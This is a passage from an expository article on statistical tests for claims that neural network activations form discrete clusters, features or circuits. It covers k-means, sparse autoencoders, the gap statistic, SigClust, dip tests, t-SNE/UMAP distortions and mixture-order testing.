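# Statistical tests for claims of discrete structure inside neural networks

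## What a claim of discrete structure says

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Many of its findings are inventories of parts, such as several kinds of refusal in a model, thousands of features in a layer, or one particular circuit that performs a task. Each is a claim of discrete structure, meaning that the network's internals come in separate units and that the researchers have found the boundaries between them. The usual methods produce an inventory from almost any data, whether or not it contains separate units, so the claim needs its own statistical test.

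### Activations, groups, latents and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons, so each activation was a point in a 512-dimensional space. Most claims of discrete structure are about how activations are arranged in such a space, which is called an activation space.

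K-means is the simplest way to sort the points into groups. The researcher picks a number k, and the algorithm places k centres. It then assigns every point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points, repeating these two steps until the assignments stop changing. For each of about 500 common tokens, Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, averaged the activations at positions where that token comes next, then used k-means to sort the averages into ten categories. The categories only partly matched parts of speech.

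A Gaussian mixture model does a similar job with probabilities. It describes the data as a weighted sum of k bell-shaped distributions, its components:

p(x) = π₁N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + πₖN(x; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here μ is the centre of a component, Σ is its spread in each direction, and the weights π add up to one. For example, the distribution of adult heights is the sum of one bell curve for women and one for men, although the sum may have only a single peak.

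Sparse autoencoders do not sort points at all. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) is its strength, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large totals of fᵢ, so most strengths are zero for any one token. An entry in the dictionary is called a latent. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a latent that is active on adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes". Researchers often call latents "features", but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two terms because "feature" has several meanings and no satisfactory formal definition. If a feature is a property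 that the model represents and uses as a unit, then whether a given latent matches one is an open question in each case.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a task. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. Some components track the number of characters in the current line, and others track the width of earlier lines. Attention heads, which relate a token to earlier ones, combine the two into an estimate of the space left on the line. Later components compare that estimate with the length of the next word, and the model predicts either the word or a line break.

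### Three meanings of "discrete"

"Discrete structure" can refer to three claims that are easy to confuse, though any one of them can be true while the other two are false. The population claim is that the activations come from two or more separate distributions. The all-or-nothing claim is that each input either has a property or lacks it, with no degrees in between. The switching claim is that as an activation changes gradually, the output holds steady and then changes abruptly.

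The line-breaking circuit shows switching on its own. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, and the averages traced one twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other and no gap that would mark off separate populations. Nor is the count something an input has or lacks. Yet the behaviour flips. In one test prompt the next word and its full stop needed ten characters, and when the researchers altered only the internal estimate of the room left, they could turn the line break on and off. (The dictionary, for its part, offered ten latents for this one curve, each active on its own stretch, an arrangement known as tiling.)

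A property can be all-or-nothing without producing separate populations in the data. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, points out that male and female are meaningful categories of people, but that men and women may answer an attitude survey in much the same way. In that case, the answers neither form two clusters nor change sharply between the sexes. With sparse autoencoders, the on-off pattern of a latent is partly a product of the tool, because the encoder sets every strength below some threshold to exactly zero. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, caution against taking an inactive latent to mean that the information is absent.

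A researcher can easily produce separate populations of activations without the other features of discrete structure. Suppose the researcher collects prompts that mention temperatures, half between 0 and 10 degrees and half between 90 and 100. A model that tracks temperature on a smooth scale would produce two clouds of activations, and a good test would correctly report two populations. But these populations result from the choice of prompts. The model still represents temperature as a matter of degree, and its output may change as gradually between 10 and 90 degrees as it does within each sampled range.

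Groups in the data and categories of content can also differ when both exist. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) re-examined a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two primary clusters, and reports that every clustering method tried selected more than two. When a language model instead labelled what each response compared time to, it found one dominant image and a long tail of rarer ones, which matched neither the original claim nor the clustering results.

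Switching is the easiest of the three to observe, because a researcher can change an activation and watch the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B of two prompts, fed the model A + α(B − A) for values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how much the output changed. For dissimilar prompts, the output stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly, and then levelled off again. In randomly initialised models, the output changed almost linearly with α, so the plateaus are a product of training. The change was also almost linear in trained models for some similar prompts, such as a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust".

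More recent experiments link the plateaus to recognisable behaviour. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations from English text in the direction of Chinese and found two basins, regions in which the later layers squeeze nearby points together. The model produced English tokens in one basin and Chinese tokens in the other. In a chat model, pushing a single token's activation into a "refusal" basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

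That is good evidence for switching, but weaker evidence for any particular number of units, because Finlayson and colleagues also found barriers between pairs of activations drawn at random from ordinary text, and none between synthetic activations built to match the real ones statistically. If almost any two real activations have a barrier between them, there must be very many basins, and a barrier between refusal and compliance does not show that those two are the model's basic states. The function of the plateaus is also unsettled. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that they may reflect a general learned robustness, with no mechanism that restores particular features.

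### Why a fitted result is not evidence

K-means divides points spread evenly along a line into three groups if k = 3 and seven if k = 7. The best achievable fit never gets worse as k grows, and it becomes perfect when every point has its own group, so a good fit does not show that the groups are real. The course notes *Introduction to Data Mining* (2018) say that clustering algorithms find clusters "even when they do not actually exist". A mixture model also returns as many components as it is given.

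Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents from the same 512 neurons. Some latents stop activating during training, and the procedure resets them so that they come to represent something. Sharkey and colleagues note that a large enough dictionary can assign one latent to each data point.

The output can still be useful. Hennig distinguishes realist aims of clustering, which concern a structure that exists whatever the analyst does, from constructive aims, where someone divides up data for convenience. A shop segmenting its customers or an engineer organising a database doesn't need true clusters. Bricken and colleagues leave the question open for their own latents, asking whether models are in some sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

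The distinction matters when people rely on the units. Two of the uses Bricken and colleagues list are monitoring a network for a specific feature and changing its behaviour by altering feature values. An alarm that sounds when a "deception" latent becomes active is reliable only if the latent covers deception as a whole, not just the part this dictionary assigned to it. Paulo and Belrose describe a harmless example of a latent missing part of what it appears to cover. A latent for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because the dictionary also holds a latent for that word. Editing depends less on the units being real, since Lamsiyah and colleagues observe that a latent can remain useful for controlling a model even when the account of its role in the model's computation is wrong. But someone who deletes a latent and concludes that the model has lost a concept is assuming that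 the unit exists.

Before any fit, the researcher makes choices that shape what comes out:

- The number of groups or latents. Besides setting the length of the inventory, it affects how repeatable the inventory is: Paulo and Belrose found that two runs agree less as the dictionary grows.
- The layer. When Janiak and colleagues made their blends after the seventh layer of a model instead of the first, the jump was still there but smoother.
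- The prompt set. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had them.
- Scaling. K-means works with distances, so a few coordinates with very large values can decide the grouping, and rescaling every coordinate to the same spread can change it. Measures of separation are sensitive too. Abrahao traces a spurious trend spanning two orders of magnitude, in an earlier version of the same work, to a measure that was not free of units.
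- Projection. Researchers often reduce activations to a few dimensions before clustering or plotting them. The character-count curve needs six dimensions to keep 95% of its variance, and a flat picture can lay distant stretches of it on top of each other. Methods that bend the space to fit it on a page can also open gaps that the original data lack.
- The random seed, which sets the starting point of the fit.

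Researchers have studied the effect of the seed most closely, and their figures vary a good deal. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed and counted a latent as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other run. They found that 30% of latents were shared for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. These percentages do not contradict each other, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ.

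The average also hides the fact that most latents in the GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the unstable ones did little damage to the reconstruction. Together, the unstable latents spanned much the same region of activation space in each run, but the way that region was divided into individual latents changed. Stability is also limited as evidence that a division is real, since a method can make the same arbitrary division every time.

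### The vocabulary of testing

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, which describes how the data would look without the claimed structure. For a claim of clusters, the null hypothesis might be that all the activations come from one bell-shaped cloud. The researcher then chooses a measure of the structure, such as how well separated the groups are, and works out what values it takes when the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a value at least as extreme as the one observed. If 20 out of 1,000 data sets generated under the null hypothesis give groups at least as well separated as the real ones, the p-value is about 0.02. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

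By convention, many fields call a result significant when p is below 0.05. If a researcher runs a single test that was fixed in advance, this threshold gives a one in twenty chance of a false positive, which here means finding structure where there is none. But six fitting choices with three options each allow 729 different analyses of the same model, and a researcher who tries many of them and reports the best has a far higher chance of a false positive.

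In a standard cautionary example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised so that it retained nothing from training. The analysis compared the network's activations on 300 film-review sentences with the labels "positive" and "negative", layer by layer and direction by direction, and some correlations had p-values below 0.05. A stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons removes these. It does not remove effects that are well above chance even in a randomised network, and ruling those out requires comparing the trained network with a randomised one.

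Power is the probability that a test detects structure that exists. If two kinds of prompt differ on average by half a standard deviation along a direction chosen beforehand, an ordinary t-test at the 0.05 level with 20 prompts of each kind detects the difference about a third of the time. Reaching 80% power takes 64 prompts of each kind. So failing to find clusters in a small sample is little evidence that there are none.

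A significant result can also support a weaker claim than the researcher wanted. Rejecting the hypothesis of "one bell-shaped cloud" rules out only that hypothesis. Given enough data, the same test would also reject it for the character-count curve, which has no clusters.

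## Comparing clusters with data that has none

Tests for more than one population measure how well separated the groups are and compare that score with the one the same procedure gives on data without groups. The tests differ mainly in where the comparison score comes from, and one of the most popular separation scores is used without any comparison score.

### Scores and uniform boxes

The silhouette measures how much closer each point is to its own group than to the next one. Let a(i) be the average distance from point i to the other members of its group, and b(i) its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

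s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

and the silhouette of a clustering is the average of s(i) over all points. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean wider separation. There is no null model. The formula also needs at least two groups, so a researcher who tries several values of k and keeps the one with the highest silhouette can never find that the data form a single cloud. Nor does a high value rule that out. Points spread evenly along a line have no groups, yet cutting the line in the middle gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.5 as reasonable evidence of structure. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, notes that many ways of choosing k tend to return more than one cluster on unstructured data.

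Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, supplied a comparison with the gap statistic. Let W_k be the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its group when there are k groups. The researcher computes W_k for the real data, then computes the same quantity, W_k*, for B random data sets without groups:

Gap(k) = E*[log W_k*] − log W_k

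Here E* is the average over the random data sets. The rule picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − s_{k+1}, where s_{k+1} allows for simulation error and equals the standard deviation of log W*_{k+1} times √(1 + 1/B). Unlike the silhouette, this rule can return k = 1.

The null model is a uniform distribution over a box. The sides of the box can follow either the original coordinates or the data's principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the manual page for a standard implementation, lists the principal-component box as the default. According to the page, the software also sums plain distances by default, although Tibshirani and colleagues proposed squared ones. Two researchers who both report "the gap statistic" may therefore have computed different quantities.

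*A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid, 2011) cites earlier reports that the gap statistic overestimates the number of clusters, and reports other failures. In a simulation of two round clusters in a plane, five standard deviations apart, the gap statistic found both only when the larger had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, the gap kept rising as k grew, so the rule could not select a value of k. Pérez-Reche's newer method computes a p-value at every k from how sharply W_k bends there, but it still draws its random data from uniform boxes.

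The Hopkins statistic involves no clustering at all. The researcher samples m of the data points and measures the distance wᵢ from each to its nearest neighbour in the data. The researcher then scatters m new points uniformly over the region that the data occupy, and measures the distance uᵢ from each of these to the nearest data point. In D dimensions,

H = Σuᵢᴰ / (Σuᵢᴰ + Σwᵢᴰ)

If the data are uniform, H follows a Beta(m, m) distribution, which is centred on 0.5 and is used to compute the p-value. If the data are clustered, many of the new points land in empty space, which moves H towards 1.

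Wright (2022), in *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?*, found that many publications and software packages replace the exponent D with 1, so the Beta distribution no longer applies. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the statistic on embeddings of benchmark prompts, also gives the formula without the exponent. Restoring the exponent does not make the statistic much more useful in activation space. In 768 dimensions, a distance that is 1% longer than another counts about 2,000 times as much, so H depends on a few of the longest distances.

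The uniform null is a bigger problem. Wright scattered 250 points evenly over a square and got a median H of 0.51. Keeping only the points inside a circle raised the median to 0.75, because the reference points still filled the corners of the square. Correlation has a similar effect. With the correct exponent, H was significant in 71% of runs on measurements of the girth, height and volume of 31 cherry trees. Wright counts this as a success in detecting clusters, but later warns in the same article that such data already violate the null, since thick trees are usually tall. The significant results reflect that correlation and are not evidence of a second population.

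### SigClust and the single Gaussian

Biostatisticians introduced SigClust in 2008 for gene-expression data, which often have far more dimensions than samples. It defines a cluster as a sample from one multivariate Gaussian, round or stretched. The test statistic is the 2-means cluster index, the within-group sum of squares divided by the total:

CI = (Σ_{i∈C₁} ‖xᵢ − x̄₁‖² + Σ_{i∈C₂} ‖xᵢ − x̄₂‖²) / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

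C₁ and C₂ are the two groups, x̄₁ and x̄₂ are their centres, and x̄ is the centre of all the data. The index is 0 if every point sits exactly on one of two separate centres, and 1 if the two centres coincide. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Split the data with k-means at k = 2 and compute the index.
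2. Estimate how widely the null Gaussian spreads in each direction.
3. Simulate many data sets from that Gaussian, each with as many points as the real one.
4. Split each simulated data set in the same way and compute its index.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated indices that are as low as the real one or lower.

When the real index is lower than every simulated one, researchers often also report a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the real index and the average of the simulated ones.

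The second step is the hard one, because a Gaussian in 768 dimensions has 295,296 separate variances and covariances. Shifting or rotating the data leaves the index unchanged, so the simulation needs only the 768 variances along the principal components, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Even these are hard to estimate when there are fewer points than dimensions. Huang and colleagues give an example with 50 points in 1,000 dimensions, where ten directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. An eigenvalue of 100 would then be estimated at about 120, by a formula they cite, and most of the small ones would be estimated at zero.

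The original SigClust estimates a background noise level from the median absolute deviation of all the entries in the data, and raises every eigenvalue below that level up to it. This "hard thresholding" can overstate the total variance, and if one direction is much stronger than the others, the simulated indices are too high and the test gives too many false positives. Huang and colleagues proposed "soft thresholding", which also subtracts a constant from the large eigenvalues to correct the total variance. Soft thresholding gives too many false positives when the strong directions are not very strong, so they recommend combining the two methods. A researcher with far more tokens than dimensions can mostly avoid the issue by using the ordinary sample eigenvalues.

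The index of a single Gaussian has a simple large-sample value. Write λ₁ for the variance along the widest direction and Σλⱼ for the total variance. The best cut into two groups goes through the middle, at right angles to the widest direction. The centre of each half then lies √(2/π) standard deviations from the overall centre, which is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. So the cut removes 2/π of the variance in that one direction and none in the others:

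expected CI = 1 − (2/π) · λ₁ / Σλⱼ

The formula gives 0.36 in one dimension, 0.75 if the top direction holds 40% of the variance, and about 0.999 for a perfectly round cloud in 768 dimensions. Values in finite samples are somewhat lower because k-means picks the best of many chance splits, so the test simulates data sets of the same size instead of relying on the formula.

Suppose a layer's activations form one Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions, with 40% of the variance in the top direction. Their index is about 0.75. A researcher who compares them with round clouds will see simulated values near 0.999, get the smallest p-value the simulation allows, and report two clusters. If the researcher instead compares them with a Gaussian that has the same covariance, the simulated values are also about 0.75, and the test gives no evidence of clusters. At least one retest of clusters in a language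 model used a covariance-matched reference.

The gap statistic has the same weakness, because W₂/W₁ is the cluster index. Comparing k = 1 with k = 2 therefore means comparing the logarithm of the real data's index with that of the reference. Suppose the cloud is stretched diagonally across coordinates that all have similar ranges. A reference box along the original coordinates does not reproduce the stretching, so its index is about 0.999, the gap rises by about 0.29 from k = 1 to k = 2, and the rule reports more than one cluster. A box along the principal components keeps the cloud's proportions, so its index is about 0.70, the gap falls, and the rule correctly reports one cluster.

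### Clusters that SigClust misses

SigClust also misses some real clusters. Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, studied two equal Gaussian clusters that differ along one direction while a second direction has a large variance. Their theorem implies that if the clusters are well separated, with a standard deviation of 1 and centers six standard deviations apart, but the standard deviation in the second direction is 10, the best 2-means split cuts across both clusters along the second direction. The index is then exactly the same as for a single Gaussian with the same covariance, so the test does not detect the clusters. This is a concern for activations if a few coordinates have very large values. Chakravarti and colleagues propose comparing the likelihoods of a single Gaussian and a mixture instead, without assuming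 that either model is true.

The test can also miss small clusters. *Powerful significance testing for unbalanced clusters* (Keefe and Marron, 2023) tested gene-expression data from 551 kidney tumours. The 2-means split had an index 11.8 standard deviations below the simulated average. Three tumours, possibly a rare subtype, also stood well apart from the rest in a plot. Separating them gave an index near 1, because three points contribute almost nothing to the total variance. The test could miss a cluster of rare refusals in a large set of prompts for the same reason.

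To make small clusters count for more, Keefe and Marron propose a weighted index that divides each cluster's sum of squares by the cluster's size raised to a power g, in both the numerator and the denominator. With g = 0 it is the ordinary index. With g = 1 it tends to separate one or two outliers from the rest of the data, whatever the data's structure. They recommend trying 0, 0.25 and 0.5 and using the value with the strongest z-score. Trying several values is a small search, so the researcher should either run the same search on the simulated data or use a stricter threshold.

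Many claims involve more than two groups, and for these Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, extended SigClust to trees. Their algorithm starts with every point on its own and merges the most similar groups until one is left. The researcher then tests the merges from the top down, each time fitting a new null Gaussian to only the points below that merge. If N is the total number of points and N_j the number below merge j, the threshold is

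α_j = α (N_j − 1) / (N − 1)

With 150 points and α = 0.05, a merge that joins 96 of them has a threshold of 0.032. This keeps the chance of any false positive in the tree at or below α.

The procedure tests a merge only if the merge above it was significant, partly because half of a Gaussian is not itself Gaussian. If the researcher kept splitting a cluster that had already passed as a single population, the test could give the pieces a small p-value that was technically correct but of no interest.

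### A small p-value without clusters

The half-Gaussian is a reminder that a small p-value rules out only the null hypothesis. Keefe and Marron call SigClust "in the strictest sense" a test of Gaussianity. The cluster index makes it sensitive to clusters in particular, but other shapes lower the index too. These are the large-sample values for three distributions that each form one population without a gap:

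| Shape of the single population | Cluster index | Gaussian with the same covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread along a line segment | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Even spread around a circle | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Double exponential (sharp peak, long tails) in one dimension | 0.50 | 0.36 |

With enough data, SigClust will give a small p-value for the segment and the circle, so curvature alone can produce a small p-value, as with the character-count curve. The moderately long tails of the double exponential push the index up, away from significance. But in a distribution with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy, a few extreme points can account for most of the total variance, and a split that isolates them has a very low index. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Cauchy, uniform and t-distributed data may not count as one cluster under their definition. They accept this because the Gaussian assumption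 makes the problem tractable when dimensions far outnumber samples.

### One peak instead of one Gaussian

Hartigan's dip test drops the bell shape and looks for more than one peak. It works on a list of single numbers, such as the positions of activations along one direction. Let F(z) be the share of the values at or below z. The dip is the largest vertical distance between F and the closest curve G that belongs to a unimodal distribution:

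dip = min_G max_z |F(z) − G(z)|

The p-value comes from simulated uniform samples. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024) explains that, in large samples, the uniform is the unimodal distribution hardest to tell from one with several peaks. A uniform reference therefore makes this test conservative, whereas a uniform box can make the gap statistic too likely to indicate clusters.

*Melodic contour does not cluster* (Cornelissen, Zuidema and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with song tempos. The test rejects a single peak for the songs of the Maidu, a Native American people (p < 0.001), which fits a tradition with distinct slow and medium tempos. It does not reject a single peak for Nuu-chah-nulth songs (p ≈ 0.08).

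A test for peaks, such as the dip test, cannot find populations that overlap heavily. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Curvature can also make the test suggest clusters that don't exist. Points spaced evenly around a circle crowd together at both ends when projected onto a line, so the dip test finds two peaks even though the circle has no gap.

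The researcher also has to choose the line. *To Cluster, or Not to Cluster* (Adolfsson, Ackerman and Brownstein, 2018) discusses using the first principal component, but the direction with the most variance may not be the one that separates the clusters. If the researcher instead picks the direction that best separates the groups and then tests on the same data, the p-value is invalid.

In *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, Helgeson and Bair (2016) keep the cluster index but replace the Gaussian null with a single-peaked one that works in many dimensions. They smooth the distribution of each coordinate just enough to leave one peak, draw new values from the result, and then apply a linear transformation to restore the correlations between coordinates. This makes skewed or flat-topped data much less likely to count as clustered merely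 because they aren't Gaussian.

Helgeson and Bair's reference distribution is still one choice among many. They note that, in several dimensions, no unimodal distribution can serve as the worst case the way the uniform does in one dimension. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) similarly warns that results can depend heavily on the region the null distribution covers. And since Helgeson and Bair's reference draws each coordinate independently before the linear step, it can't reproduce a ring or a horseshoe, so curved data can still give a small p-value even without clusters.

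The dist-dip test also handles many dimensions, by applying the dip test to the distances between all pairs of points. Clusters should produce a peak of short distances within them and a peak of long distances between them. The number of peaks can differ from the number of clusters, and Adolfsson and colleagues show three clusters that produce only two peaks. In simulations, *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) found that the test was almost always right, including on three close clusters in two dimensions. The test also treated one Gaussian with a few outliers as a single cluster, which is the desired answer if the outliers are noise but the wrong one if they are a rare type.

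High dimensions are much harder. Take two round clusters in 768 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres six standard deviations apart. Along the line between the centres they barely touch. But squared distances within a cluster average 1,536, with a standard deviation of about 78, and squared distances between the clusters average only 36 more. The two peaks merge completely. For them to come apart, the centres would have to be more than about 12 standard deviations apart. (The p-value is doubtful as well, because 1,000 points yield 499,500 distances that are far from independent, and the standard dip test assumes independent values.)

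Cornelissen and colleagues used the dist-dip test to check whether the melodies of folk songs and chants fall into types such as "arch" and "descending". They first tried it on synthetic data with five well-separated clusters, where each melody was a list of 50 pitches. The test missed the clusters, with a p-value of about 1, but found them after the researchers reduced the data to ten dimensions with UMAP. On real melodies, the test found no clusters even with UMAP.

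They concede that UMAP can suggest clusters that do not exist, but argue that this strengthens a negative result. That is mostly right, but it also means that a positive result from the same procedure would be weak evidence. The argument assumes that UMAP would not hide real clusters, and only the synthetic data test that assumption.

### What t-SNE and UMAP plots can show

Many claims about clusters begin with a plot in which activations form separate islands. The usual tools are UMAP and an older method, t-SNE. Both try to keep neighbours together, and neither tries to preserve long distances. In t-SNE, the probability that point i has point j as a neighbour is

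p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that matter. The algorithm then looks for positions on the page that give similar probabilities.

If every squared distance grows by the same constant C, the numerator and every term of the denominator are multiplied by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), so the probabilities and the plot do not change. But as C grows, all the points become almost equally far from one another, and the separation between clusters in the data gradually disappears.

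Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this fact to prove several theorems. For any data set and any fraction ε, there is another data set with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette ε times as large. A plot of two perfectly separated groups, with a silhouette of 1, can therefore come from data whose silhouette is arbitrarily close to zero. They also prove that data sets whose points are arbitrarily close to equidistant can produce every possible t-SNE plot. As an example, they made a data set that has almost the same plot as an existing data set of 2,638 cells but much weaker clusters.

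These theorems show what is possible with deliberately constructed data, so they don't establish how often ordinary activations would produce false islands. The counterfeit data also keep the order of the original distances, and so retain a faint version of the original grouping. The proofs do establish that nobody can judge the strength of a clustering from a t-SNE plot. Nearly equidistant points are also not unusual, since the squared distances within the 768-dimensional clusters above typically vary by only about 5%. Bergam and colleagues review earlier proofs that t-SNE does display sufficiently well-separated clusters. A researcher would therefore see islands if the clusters were real, but might also see them if the clusters barely existed.

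Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, studied how neighbor embedding plots misrepresent ordinary data. They held a finished plot fixed, moved one extra point gradually through the original space and tracked where it would land in the plot. At some places, its plotted position jumps. One kind of jump separates overlapping groups, so points between them land in one cluster or the other. In image data, pictures that a classifier scored as ambiguous landed inside well-separated clusters. The other kind breaks a continuous cloud into many small pieces, mostly when perplexity is low.

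The evidence that UMAP produces false clusters is mainly experimental, but *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (Yang, 2026) proves that UMAP is equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard method that groups points by their links to near neighbours. The equivalence is exact for one choice of similarity function and approximate for UMAP's default. A UMAP plot is therefore closer to the output of a clustering algorithm than to a neutral picture of the data, so its agreement with a clustering is not independent confirmation of the clusters. Clusters also tend to look tighter in UMAP plots than in t-SNE plots because UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, as *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) explains.

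*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used UMAP on measurements of how a model's components respond to different tokens. The researchers redrew the map with neighbour settings from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear every time. This removes patterns that appear only at some settings, but not distortions that all the settings share. A researcher can check for those by running UMAP with the same settings on Gaussian data that has the same covariance but no clusters, and seeing whether clusters appear there too.

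## Testing how many components a mixture has

The tests described so far can reject a single population, but many claims are about a specific number of groups, such as three kinds of refusal. To support such a claim with a mixture model, a researcher compares a fit with k components to a fit with k + 1. The larger model always fits at least as well, so the comparison needs a threshold for how much better it must fit to justify the extra component.

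### Why the usual likelihood-ratio test fails

The likelihood of a model is the probability density it gives to the observed data. Write ℓₖ for the natural logarithm of the highest likelihood that k components can reach. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

λ = 2(ℓₖ₊₁ − ℓₖ)

Wilks proved in 1938 that, in ordinary models, λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution when the smaller model is true, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of extra parameters. In one dimension, an extra Gaussian component adds three parameters (a mean, a variance and a weight), so Wilks's rule would put the 5% threshold at 7.8.

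The rule assumes that exactly one setting of the larger model's parameters reproduces the truth, and that this setting is not at the edge of the permitted range. Mixtures break both conditions. Suppose the data come from one Gaussian and the researcher fits two. If the second component has a weight of zero, the larger model reproduces the truth whatever that component's mean and variance are. It also reproduces the truth at any weight if both components match the true Gaussian. A weight of zero is also at the edge of the permitted range. In practice, the fitting procedure can try the second component in every possible position and keep the one where a few extra points happen to fall.

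*On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (Shi and Drton, 2024) recounts how the consequences took decades to work out. In the simplest case, the main component is a standard normal and the second has the same variance but an unknown mean and weight. Even then, λ does not converge to a fixed distribution as the number of points, n, increases. It grows at the rate of log log n, as Hartigan conjectured in 1985 and Liu and Shao proved in 2004. This growth is so slow that the 5% threshold given by the formula rises only from about 4.9 for 1,000 points to about 5.7 for ten million.

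When the variances are unknown, there is no best fit, because the likelihood grows without limit as the variance of a component centred on one data point shrinks towards zero. Researchers therefore set a lower bound on the variances, but the test's threshold then depends on that bound. Shi and Drton cite simulations from 1994 in which the distribution of λ fell between the chi-square distributions with four and five degrees of freedom when the bound was 10⁻⁶, and between those with five and six when it was 10⁻¹⁰. If λ had a chi-square distribution with six degrees of freedom, the threshold of 7.8 would give false positives about 25% of the time. In 768 dimensions, if each component has its own full covariance matrix, the likelihood can grow without limit on any group of 768 points or fewer.

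*Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2019) analyses another difficulty, which is that pulling two Gaussians slightly apart changes the density in almost the same way as widening one Gaussian. A small separation therefore shows up only in finer details of the shape. For two equally large components with an unknown common variance, halving a small separation makes the remaining signal about 16 times weaker, so a test needs about 256 times as many points to detect it.

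### Bootstrap, EM test and split test

The parametric bootstrap replaces the missing formula with simulation:

1. Fit k and k + 1 components to the data and compute λ.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size from the fitted k-component model.
3. Fit both models to the simulated data and compute λ again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the real one.

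SigClust works the same way with a different score. Step 3 takes the most computation. The standard fitting method, the EM algorithm, alternates between estimating the probability that each point belongs to each component and re-estimating the components from those probabilities. It can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal, so researchers run it from several starting points. When k is at least two, a test with 999 simulated data sets and ten starts per fit takes 20,000 EM runs.

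Kasahara and Shimotsu (2019) proved that the bootstrap is valid here for Gaussian mixtures, although Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020) later wrote in *Universal Inference* that nobody had proved it for mixtures. The 2019 proof is a large-sample result, so it doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate at any particular sample size.

The EM test avoids most of the simulation by restricting the search:

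1. Fix the new component's weight at a few values, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. For each, find the best fit, with a penalty that keeps the variances away from zero.
2. From each of these fits, run a small, fixed number of EM steps in which the weight can change.
3. Compare the largest improvement over the k-component model with its known large-sample distribution.

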